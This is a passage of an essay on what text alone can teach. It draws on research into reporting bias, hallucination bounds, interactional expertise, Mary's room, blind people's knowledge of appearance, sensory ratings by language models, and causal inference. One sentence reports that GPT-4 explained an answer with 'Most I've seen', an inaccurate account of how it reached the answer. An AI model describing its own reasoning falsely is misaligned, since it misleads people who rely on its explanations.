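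Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three central tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group made more partial progress, though, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

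Both groups in the trial could read the web, so it measured what AI models added to reading, and no group had a human teacher for comparison. The trial therefore doesn't show that written advice can't teach laboratory skill. With so few people finishing, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also gave some wrong advice, often recommending the wrong materials in a task that needed careful planning before any work at the bench. These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may give better advice.

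One task was to keep cells alive, which takes clean handling and an eye for whether the cells look healthy. Experts had expected beginners to find this hard without a mentor, but 55% of those without AI models succeeded, as did 69% of those with them. Both groups had weeks of practice and access to videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach such skills better than text does. If so, video contains some of what text leaves out, and multimodal models can learn from video.

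### The colour of sheep

Other things go unwritten because everybody knows them. Someone who judged the usual colour of sheep by counting English phrases would conclude that nearly all sheep are black. According to the blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016), "black sheep" is about 25 times as common as "white sheep" in English, 12 times in German and 3 times in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by three to two.

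Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for gaps between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile. They explain the bias using Grice's principle that speakers try to be informative, which gives them little reason to say what the listener already knows.

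Writers still reveal much of what they take for granted. Someone who writes that both their legs hurt reveals that people normally have two legs. Writing "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break. A reader could learn a lot from such clues by asking why each writer bothered to say something, but would miss them by only counting phrases. Gordon and Van Durme also list facts so basic that they think people never state them, such as that nobody can walk through walls, though these facts now appear in print because of their list.

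Early language models picked up few of the clues to what writers leave unstated. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that the models of the time knew some unstated facts but exaggerated how often rare events, such as dying, happen, even more than their training text did. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are least likely to mention an object's colour when the object has only one typical colour, which should make such colours especially hard to learn from text.

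*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) then tested much larger text-only models by asking them to choose from 11 colours for each of 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach. Picking the colour that appeared most often next to the object's name in Google's digitised books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The smallest version of GPT-3 scored 20%, but the largest scored 82% and Google's PaLM 81%, after seeing five examples. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that the large models had remembered longer passages that state the colours, but even then the models would have got the colours from text, despite reporting bias.

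Larger models do not overcome every kind of reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on captioned pictures. A person who posts a photograph of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. Kamath and colleagues estimate that in a collection of about two billion captions, only 0.1% describe where one object is relative to another, and another 0.1% mention what is absent. Models trained on these captions did barely better than chance at telling "left of", "right of", "on" and "under" apart, and making them larger hardly helped. But several leading commercial models, whose training data are secret, scored above 90%.

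People can easily describe the details that captions usually leave out when asked. With ordinary instructions, 2% of captions mentioned that something was absent from the picture, but 52% did when Kamath and colleagues asked for this. A model can work out the colour of carrots from indirect hints in many documents, but a caption may be the only text from which it could learn where a cup stood in a particular photograph.

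### Facts that appear once or never

The position of that cup, like a person's birthday, is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule or other fact implies it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a language model will state falsehoods about such facts at a predictable minimum rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that can answer questions or decline to.

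Both proofs use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much one has not yet seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5%. Many single sightings suggest that many species have not yet been seen.

Suppose a model's training text gives people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If people ask the model about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of the questions will concern someone whose birthday the text never gave. The model can only guess at these, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. It could recall every birthday in the text, including the 20 million that appear only once, and still get nearly 20% of the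 answers wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives the minimum error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once (0.20), *N* is the number of statements (100 million), and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, which leaves 0.18 − δ. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, meaning how far its confidence departs from the actual frequencies in the text. Training a model to predict text tends to keep δ small, so such a model would get at least about 18% of the answers wrong.

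A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it had not read the birthday. It would then no longer imitate its training text, in which people seldom mention a birthday just to say they don't know it. That would make δ large, and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raised the expected score. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one gained one, the same guess would lower the score by almost nine points on average.

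Declining to answer would help the imagined reader meet the demand for truth but not for completeness, because it still wouldn't know the person's birthday. An agent could find out by asking the person.

In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), errors rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases but worsened calibration. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's original bound on errors becomes uninformative when the training text is very large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to avoid this. They also say there is no statistical reason for errors on facts the text repeats often, or on facts that follow from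 rules, such as sums.

The imagined reader has read every document, not just a sample, so it would know every recorded birthday. It would have difficulty with birthdays that nobody had recorded and with documents that people have yet to write.

### When documents are wrong

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains plenty. Gordon and Van Durme used a program called Knext, which extracts general claims from books, news and blogs. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Believing the more frequent claim gives the right answer here, but not for the colour of sheep. In an earlier evaluation of Knext, people gave higher acceptability ratings to claims it had found more than once than to those it had found only once, but further repetition made little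 difference. Some claims are true when people write them but later become false. Web pages from George W. Bush's presidency still call him the president, so the reader would have to keep track of dates.

Comparing documents, as historians do, can settle many contradictions, but it can't expose a mistake that nobody has contradicted in writing. The idea that the laser's electrodes needed precise machining was mistaken, but somebody had to try using a file or a banister rail to show it. Theory would not have helped much. One of the laser's developers told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting one another.

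### Learning a science by talking

Collins's later work supports the reader's side of the argument. Since 1972 he has spent much of his time among physicists who look for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), without doing their physics. He and the sociologist Robert Evans argue that someone can learn to speak a field's language fluently without being able to practise it, as Physics World's *Spot the physicist* explains. They call this interactional expertise. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that a panel of physicists took Collins for an experienced gravitational-wave physicist after he answered seven questions set by a specialist.

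Collins (2016) describes a harder test, with eight technical questions and more people for comparison. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers.

| Who answered | Mark |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Three well-informed physicists from other fields | 19 |
| Two well-informed social scientists | 17 |

A gap of two marks means little with so few people, but Collins did much better than the physicists from other fields. He also marked the answers himself, and gave his own 28 and the specialists' 23. He and his colleagues found something similar with colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives. He says in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that questioners could not tell the colour-blind people's answers from those of people with normal colour vision.

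Collins learned this much by talking with physicists, who answered his questions and could correct his mistakes for decades. The imagined reader might learn it from transcripts, but those would contain only the answers to other people's questions. Collins also came to physics with a lifetime of seeing and handling things.

Collins says that people with interactional expertise, who can talk fluently about a field, can make judgments as good as practitioners' but "still can't do the stuff". His laser study suggests that they may also be unable to teach the practical skill, since both attempts to learn from someone who knew the details but had never built the laser failed.

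## Whether words can teach what the senses teach

Collins's colour-blind speakers could talk about colour as well as people with normal vision, but that doesn't show they knew everything about it. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson asked what someone would still have to learn about colour after reading every scientific fact about it.

### Mary and the tomato

Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned about the world from black-and-white books and a black-and-white television. She knows which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and the brain, and why people then say "red". One day someone lets her out and she sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. His argument runs roughly as follows:

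1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colour.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. Therefore some facts are not physical facts.

Jackson used this argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and later abandoned it. The question about reading doesn't depend on his conclusion. If steps 2 and 3 are right, Mary's books left out a fact about colour, whether or not that fact is physical, and the imagined reader of all text would lack it too. The reader would be worse off than Mary, who has at least seen black, white, shapes and movement.

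The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected step 2. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She notices at once because she knows exactly how blue and yellow would each affect her nervous system, and the banana has the effect of blue. Dennett thought that people find step 2 obvious only because they can't imagine knowing *every* physical fact. But his story shows only that Mary could identify blue by its effects on her, which she could also do with an instrument that measures light. Most philosophers still think that she would be learning what blue looks like.

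Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis accepted that Mary learns something but denied that it is a fact. In their view she gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it at a glance. If they are right, the imagined reader could know every fact about colour and would fail only the demand for use. This reply is harder to defend if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. Earl Conee raised another difficulty by supposing that Mary cannot form mental images. While she stares at the tomato she knows what red looks like, yet she can't imagine it, so her knowledge can't consist in that ability.

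Another reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that the evening star is a planet and then learns that the morning star is one too. Mary already knew that tomatoes put people into a certain brain state. Once she is in that state herself, she can think of it as "this", using a concept available only to someone who has had the experience. On this account, the reader would know every fact about seeing red but would lack one way of thinking about it. Whether that counts as complete knowledge depends on whether completeness covers ways of thinking as well as facts. Critics answer that a new way of thinking about something usually brings a new fact with it, such as that Venus also appears in the morning. If Mary now thinks of the brain state by how it feels, then how it feels seems to be something she didn't know.

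All these philosophers except Dennett agree that Mary could not get from her books what she gets from seeing the tomato, but they disagree about whether to call it a fact, an ability or a concept. Much of what people learn by sight is less mysterious, such as the fact that flamingos are pink or that a giraffe is taller than an elephant, and experiments can test how much of this words can convey.

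### What people born blind know about appearance

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" meant how the flowers feel to the touch. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) cite evidence in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that Locke underestimated blind people. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom two psychologists studied in the 1980s, already knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive them.

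Kim and colleagues gave cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, to 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement between the groups and 0 means none.

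| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest part of appearance to describe. Sighted people sorted animals into white, pink, black and grey piles, but the blind group's sorting showed no such groups. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

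The mistakes suggest that blind participants had worked out what animals look like from what kind of animal each one is. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight did. Of the blind participants, 55% correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, whereas three-quarters of the sighted said skin. Inference works poorly for colour because an animal's kind is a poor guide to it. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white.

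The claim that descriptions play only a small part is less certain. Colour may be easy to describe but seldom mentioned, because of reporting bias. In a reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language does not help people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the blind participants' poor results on colour may reflect what sighted people mention more than how blind people learn.

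A later experiment tested inference more directly, with objects whose colours have a purpose. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half don't, such as an instruction manual. A typical blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted participant's. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as to catch a child's attention with bright colours, while sighted participants were more likely to mention a book they owned.

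Blind people seem to infer what they can and memorise the rest less reliably. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier work only half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, although most knew that school buses are yellow. The imagined reader of all text would have no such trouble with arbitrary facts, because it would remember every sentence that gave an animal's colour. GPT-4, which Hauptman and colleagues treat as trained only on text, gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls (a kind of salamander). Its estimates of the number of colours in the experiment's objects correlated at about 0.5 with people's, though its figure for scrapbooking tape was far higher than any person's. Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", which is a reason not to take its explanations as reports of how it reached its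 answers.

### Orange lies between red and yellow

Knowing that bananas are yellow is different from knowing how yellow relates to other colours. In a 2018 study, Saysani, Corballis and Corballis found that blind and sighted adults largely agree on which colours resemble each other. For example, blind people know that orange is more like yellow than like green. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Saysani, Corballis and Corballis did find a difference. When people sorted words into categories, the blind and sighted groups did about equally well except with colours. Sighted people sorted colours in fairly similar ways, but blind people varied much more, apparently depending on how they had come across the words.

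Blind people also seem to use colour less in their thinking, even when they know what colour things are. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which blind people who correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar two items were. It seems that people don't automatically use a fact learned from conversation the way they would if they had learned it by sight.

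### Gestures and touch

Verbal tests may favour knowledge that people learned through words. So Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they produced a gesture for things people hold, such as a spoon, but blind participants produced gestures for fewer of the animals and fewer of the large objects, such as a bridge. Blind participants also traced outlines in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants.

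The same people then wrote down features of each thing. The blind group mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than the sighted group, though they had drawn those shapes in the air less often. It seems people can know in words that something is long and arched without having an outline ready to trace. Another explanation is that people learn to draw in the air partly by watching others, so the gestures may understate what blind participants knew. Both explanations fit the results for bridges. But blind participants also wrote less about the colour and size of animals, and some said they didn't know how certain animals move, so part of the difference must lie in what they knew.

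In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind since birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted ones, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group gave vision an average of 4.09 and the sighted group 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group rated touch higher on average, at 3.35 against 2.74, and did so in every category except animals. Speed and colleagues asked about people in general because they expected blind participants to answer zero about their own vision. The ratings for vision therefore show that blind people know which things others mostly see.

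Blind people are a poor stand-in for a reader with no senses because they can still touch and hear. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* uses "remappable" for properties such as size and shape, which people usually learn by sight but can also learn by touch. Locke similarly argued that a blind person can learn a statue's shape from a description because they have felt other shapes. A blind listener likewise interprets a description of a giraffe's neck using their experience of necks and length. Animals such as giraffes are harder to learn about because few people touch them. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's judgements of similarity differed more for birds and mammals than for places such as swamps and bays.

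Colour is the best test of what words alone can teach, since only sight detects it. Blind people learn how shades are related and much of what colours are for, but they are less reliable about which things have which colour. Their other senses probably help them learn even this much, for example when someone who knows what warmth feels like learns that red is a "warm" colour.

### Colour words in text-only models

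A text-only model has no sensation of warmth to compare with red. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models still arrange colour words roughly the way people see colours. They used a standard colour space in which colours that look alike are close together, with one scale for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. They then measured which of a model's vectors for 18 common colour words were close together.

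The two arrangements matched in part. In BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, the vectors nearest to "violet" included those for "purple", "lavender" and "pink". The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities reached about 0.25, compared with up to 0.17 for a simple count of which words appear near each colour word. So word counts alone capture some of the pattern, and training captured a little more.

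Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula to convert BERT's vectors into positions in the colour space. It scored about 0.75 higher than a formula fitted to shuffled colours, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. BERT's vectors therefore contain information about colour, but the researchers needed measurements of real colours to extract it.

These models are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed early on that a text-only system could learn some of the structure of a sense it lacked.

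### Smell, touch and the muscles

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to about 4,442 words and 18 features. Large groups of people had already rated the words. Six features concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head. The other seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, did not name a sense or a part of the body. The researchers asked four models from 2023 the same questions. At first the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience, for example, a flower by smelling it. Speed and colleagues had worded their questions to blind participants in much the same way.

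GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how pleasant a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The researchers also compared the models' ratings with those of individual people, who disagree among themselves. The table shows how many features had no sign that a model's ratings differed more from a person's than another person's did.

| Model | Features without a named sense or body part (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
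|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, and both could be true. A recipe writer, for example, tells the cook to knead the dough but not which shoulder muscles to use.

To estimate what pictures add, the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, treating the first model in each pair as trained on images and the second as trained on text alone. They also measured how strongly each feature correlates with vision in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can picture a thing and 0.01 for how much they taste it. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger on features more strongly correlated with vision, and the strength of that correlation accounted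 for 70% of the variation in the advantage. For Gemini's advantage over PaLM, the figure was 26%.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides pictures, and its developers have not published the details of its training. Hauptman and colleagues counted a version of GPT-4 from the same month as text-only. If they are right, pictures can't explain its advantage, but if Xu and colleagues are right, the results Hauptman and colleagues got for GPT-4 don't show what language can teach by itself. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that the more sensory information language carries, the harder it is to separate learning from words and learning from the senses.

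### Asked to rate and asked to list

More recent models come much closer to people's ratings of how words relate to the senses. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things, including colour, taste, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average. The estimated correlation between two groups of people is about 0.89 in the paper's main text but 0.78 in its appendix, and the best model nearly reached the lower figure. For the five sensory ratings alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89. Training on images doesn't seem to be essential for this, since the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 and the related Qwen3-VL 8B, which was trained on images, scored only 0.30. Models still did poorly on movement, where several leading ones scored below 0.2 and larger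 ones were not reliably better.

The same models did much worse when they could answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, feelings and inner states, social life, and association with other words. Then they checked whether, for example, the words that made people think of feelings also made the models list feelings. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. A second experiment with other words gave a similar result. The models did better on concrete words, reaching 0.53.

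The models' results differ between the two tasks because a rating question specifies what to consider. When asked how strongly "justice" relates to emotion, a model can draw on everything it has read about people who were angry at an unfair verdict. When asked what comes to mind, it has to choose what to mention, and the models chose word associations more often than people did and feelings less often. This is a natural result of training on which words occur together. A person who hears "justice" may remember being blamed for something a brother did. The model has read many such stories but lived none of them, and the open question doesn't prompt it to use one.

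The gap is large partly because the models were compared with a ceiling based on group averages. That ceiling measures how well the average of one large group of people matches the average of another, and single people are much less predictable. By the standard formula behind the paper's estimates, one person's answers in the second experiment would correlate with the average of 30 people at only about 0.5. The best model reached 0.36. A model that answers the same question ten times is arguably more like one person than like a crowd. Even so, the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, which independent individual quirks would not produce.

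### Whether pictures help

A fairer test of what pictures add is to compare a text-only model with a version of the same model further trained with images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back.

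Training on images raised the score by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, scored 69%, and people scored 86%. A separate test measured how close together the models' vectors placed words with similar sensory meanings. The versions trained on images did no better on it than the text-only ones, and sometimes did worse.

The models in this study are about two years old, and newer ones may learn more from pictures. The result also covers only one way of learning from pictures, in which developers add images to a finished language model, often with captions that leave out where things are. It shows that a system can take in millions of pictures and hardly get better at answering questions about what people see and feel, but it doesn't show that little can be learned by seeing.

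### What red is like

These experiments all test what people and models know about how sensory qualities are related to each other and to things. Mary had all of this knowledge in her room, including the colour chart, and could have sorted the animals correctly, rated every noun and placed orange between red and yellow. So even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model, or a reader, knew what Mary learned from seeing the tomato.

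Locke raised a related problem when he supposed that a violet might produce in one person the experience a marigold produces in another. Both would have learned to call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", so they might never discover the difference. If this is possible, two people can agree on how all the colours are related and still see them differently, much as the relabelled sentences about salt and ice stayed true of different things.

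Some philosophers doubt that a person could see colours swapped without anyone noticing, because colours are not arranged evenly. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, for example, so a person who saw them swapped would disagree with others about which was lighter. A detailed enough account of how colours are related might fit only one set of experiences, but it would not be enough to give the reader those experiences. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. This works, if it does, because the person has seen the neighbours, whereas a reader that knows only text has seen no colours from which to imagine others.

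More data would not obviously help. A digital photograph of a tomato is a list of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point, and somebody could print the list in a book. The imagined reader would then have the same data as a model trained on the photograph. Mary could have had that book in her room, and she would not have learned from it what red looks like. If the image-trained model has something Mary lacked, it must come from how the model processes the numbers, and no test in these studies could detect it.

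## Whether reading can teach cause and effect

Accurate records can mislead a reader about causes, as in the example of the salted paths. This is true even though causes might seem easier to learn about from text than colours, since knowing why things happen does not depend on any particular sense. Researchers have proved theorems about when data can reveal causes, and these bear directly on what a reader could learn.

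### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, seeing, involves inferring one thing from observing another, such as how likely a patient who took a drug is to survive, written P(survival | drug). The second, doing, concerns what would happen if someone intervened, such as how likely patients would be to survive if everybody were given the drug, written P(survival | do(drug)). The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

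The survival rate among patients who took a drug can differ sharply from the rate if everyone took it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. The drug helps those patients, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. The records show that 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Of the patients who died untreated, the drug would have saved about 2%.

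Bareinboim and colleagues can give these answers only because they invented the disease and know how it works. Someone who has only the records may be unable to tell which of two things causes the other. Suppose a factory's logbook shows, at thousands of moments, whether a pump was running (X = 1) or off (X = 0), and whether a valve was open (Y = 1) or shut (Y = 0). X and Y are each 1 half the time, and they match 80% of the time.

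| | Valve shut (Y = 0) | Valve open (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pump off (X = 0) | 40% | 10% |
| Pump on (X = 1) | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps pressure from the pump opens the valve, so X causes Y. If an engineer then switches the pump on by hand, the valve has a 0.8 chance of being open. Or perhaps a sensor on the valve starts the pump, so Y causes X. Switching the pump on by hand then bypasses the sensor and doesn't affect the valve, which still has a 0.5 chance of being open. Both explanations predict exactly the same logbook, so a million more entries would make the percentages more precise without showing which explanation is right. Switching the pump on by hand a few dozen times would almost certainly show this.

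### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost any system, knowing everything at one level leaves some questions at the levels above it unanswered.

The exact statement is about structural causal models, which have a finite set of observed variables and some unobserved background factors that vary by chance. A function computes each observed variable from some of the others and some of the background factors, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Two models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model with the same variables that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. The theorem is that the set of models with any collapse has measure zero in the space of all models, where models that agree at all three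 levels count as one. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being in that set.

Observations alone never answer every question about interventions, because every model has a rival that predicts the same observations but different effects of some intervention. Experiments do occasionally answer every question about what would have happened, for example when Y is always an exact copy of X, but they usually leave some open. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial survive, and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a treated patient dies, the trial can't show whether that patient would have lived without the treatment. Someone who acts in the world therefore has the same difficulty as a reader in answering questions about what would have happened.

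Pearl (2018) argued that systems that only learn associations could not do seven kinds of task. But the theorem still allows some causal questions to be answered from observations, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as ruling them all out. It applies when no further assumptions are made, and modest assumptions can help a great deal. For example, if A and B each tend to occur with C but not with each other, C is probably not causing both, since A and B would then tend to occur together too. This reasoning assumes only that no two influences cancel out exactly.

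### Experiments that somebody wrote down

The main reply in defense of reading is that text contains much more than observations. If the logbook included the note "switched the pump on by hand 40 times, valve open 33 times", a reader could tell which explanation was right. Scientific papers report experiments, repair manuals describe what happens when someone replaces a part, and encyclopedias state that one thing causes another. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading about an experiment does not turn its results into mere observations.

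Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text gives language models a "loop hole" in the theorem, but deny that using it amounts to understanding causes. In their example, a scientist can work out from measurements and suitable assumptions that air gets colder with altitude, while a language model can read it in Wikipedia. They describe the difference with a second causal model, whose variables are facts about the first. Its observations might include the sentence "altitude affects temperature", which answers a question about intervening in the first model. A language model can learn which answers go with such questions, much as it learns any other pattern in text.

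Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the relevant causal fact and giving that answer reduced the training error. They call this reciting, and say that learning from measurements is arguably what people mean by understanding. They admit that they cannot prove the conjecture, because they would have to identify the causal facts in the training text and show that these were the best answers by the standard used in training.

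Zečević and colleagues' own tests give their claim mixed support. They asked questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% right, and all of them after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-4 got them all right without examples. It also answered all six questions about chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It could not have learned what a Quab causes from an ordinary document, so it must have applied a general rule, unless it had seen the test. The researchers suspect it had seen some of their questions, because they had published an earlier version of the paper and had sent queries to OpenAI.

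Their use of "recitation" is also a problem. Most people who know why mountains are colder than valleys learned it from a teacher or a book. If that is recitation, so is most human knowledge of causes. A better test would be a what-if question, such as how the temperature in an unheated balloon basket changes as the balloon rises.

### Learning to experiment from records

A reader who could use every recorded cause would still not know the causes that nobody had tested, but it might have learned from the record how to test for them. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments, and then carry out new ones successfully.

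One experiment used a small simulated world with five variables, A to E. The causal links between them changed with each episode. An agent first had five turns, enough to set each variable once and see how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose which variable to set and to what value.

Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to predict the actions in records of an expert program, without letting it practise. The expert set every variable in turn, worked out the causes and then took the best action. In all these records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path from the strongest one. The agent did its five experiments, noticed the effect and used it to score close to the maximum. An agent that had only memorised causes from the records would have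 ignored D.

Simpler strategies could also have scored well, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value of E. Lampinen and colleagues therefore compared the agent's choices with those of two such strategies and two methods based only on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's best action significantly more often than they matched the choices of any of these four. In another version, a signal marked which five of the ten variables mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that set before.

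A harder task used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the agent could alter objects to find out which. It learned better if it was also trained to predict short explanations, such as that the correct feature was shape. In a related test, the rewarded object in the training records always stood out in all three features at once, so the records could not show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

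Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only by predicting text. Its instructions included four examples in which the correct feature was, say, colour or shape. It then had to run experiments in a case where the correct feature was texture. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but failed when they showed only the actions and results.

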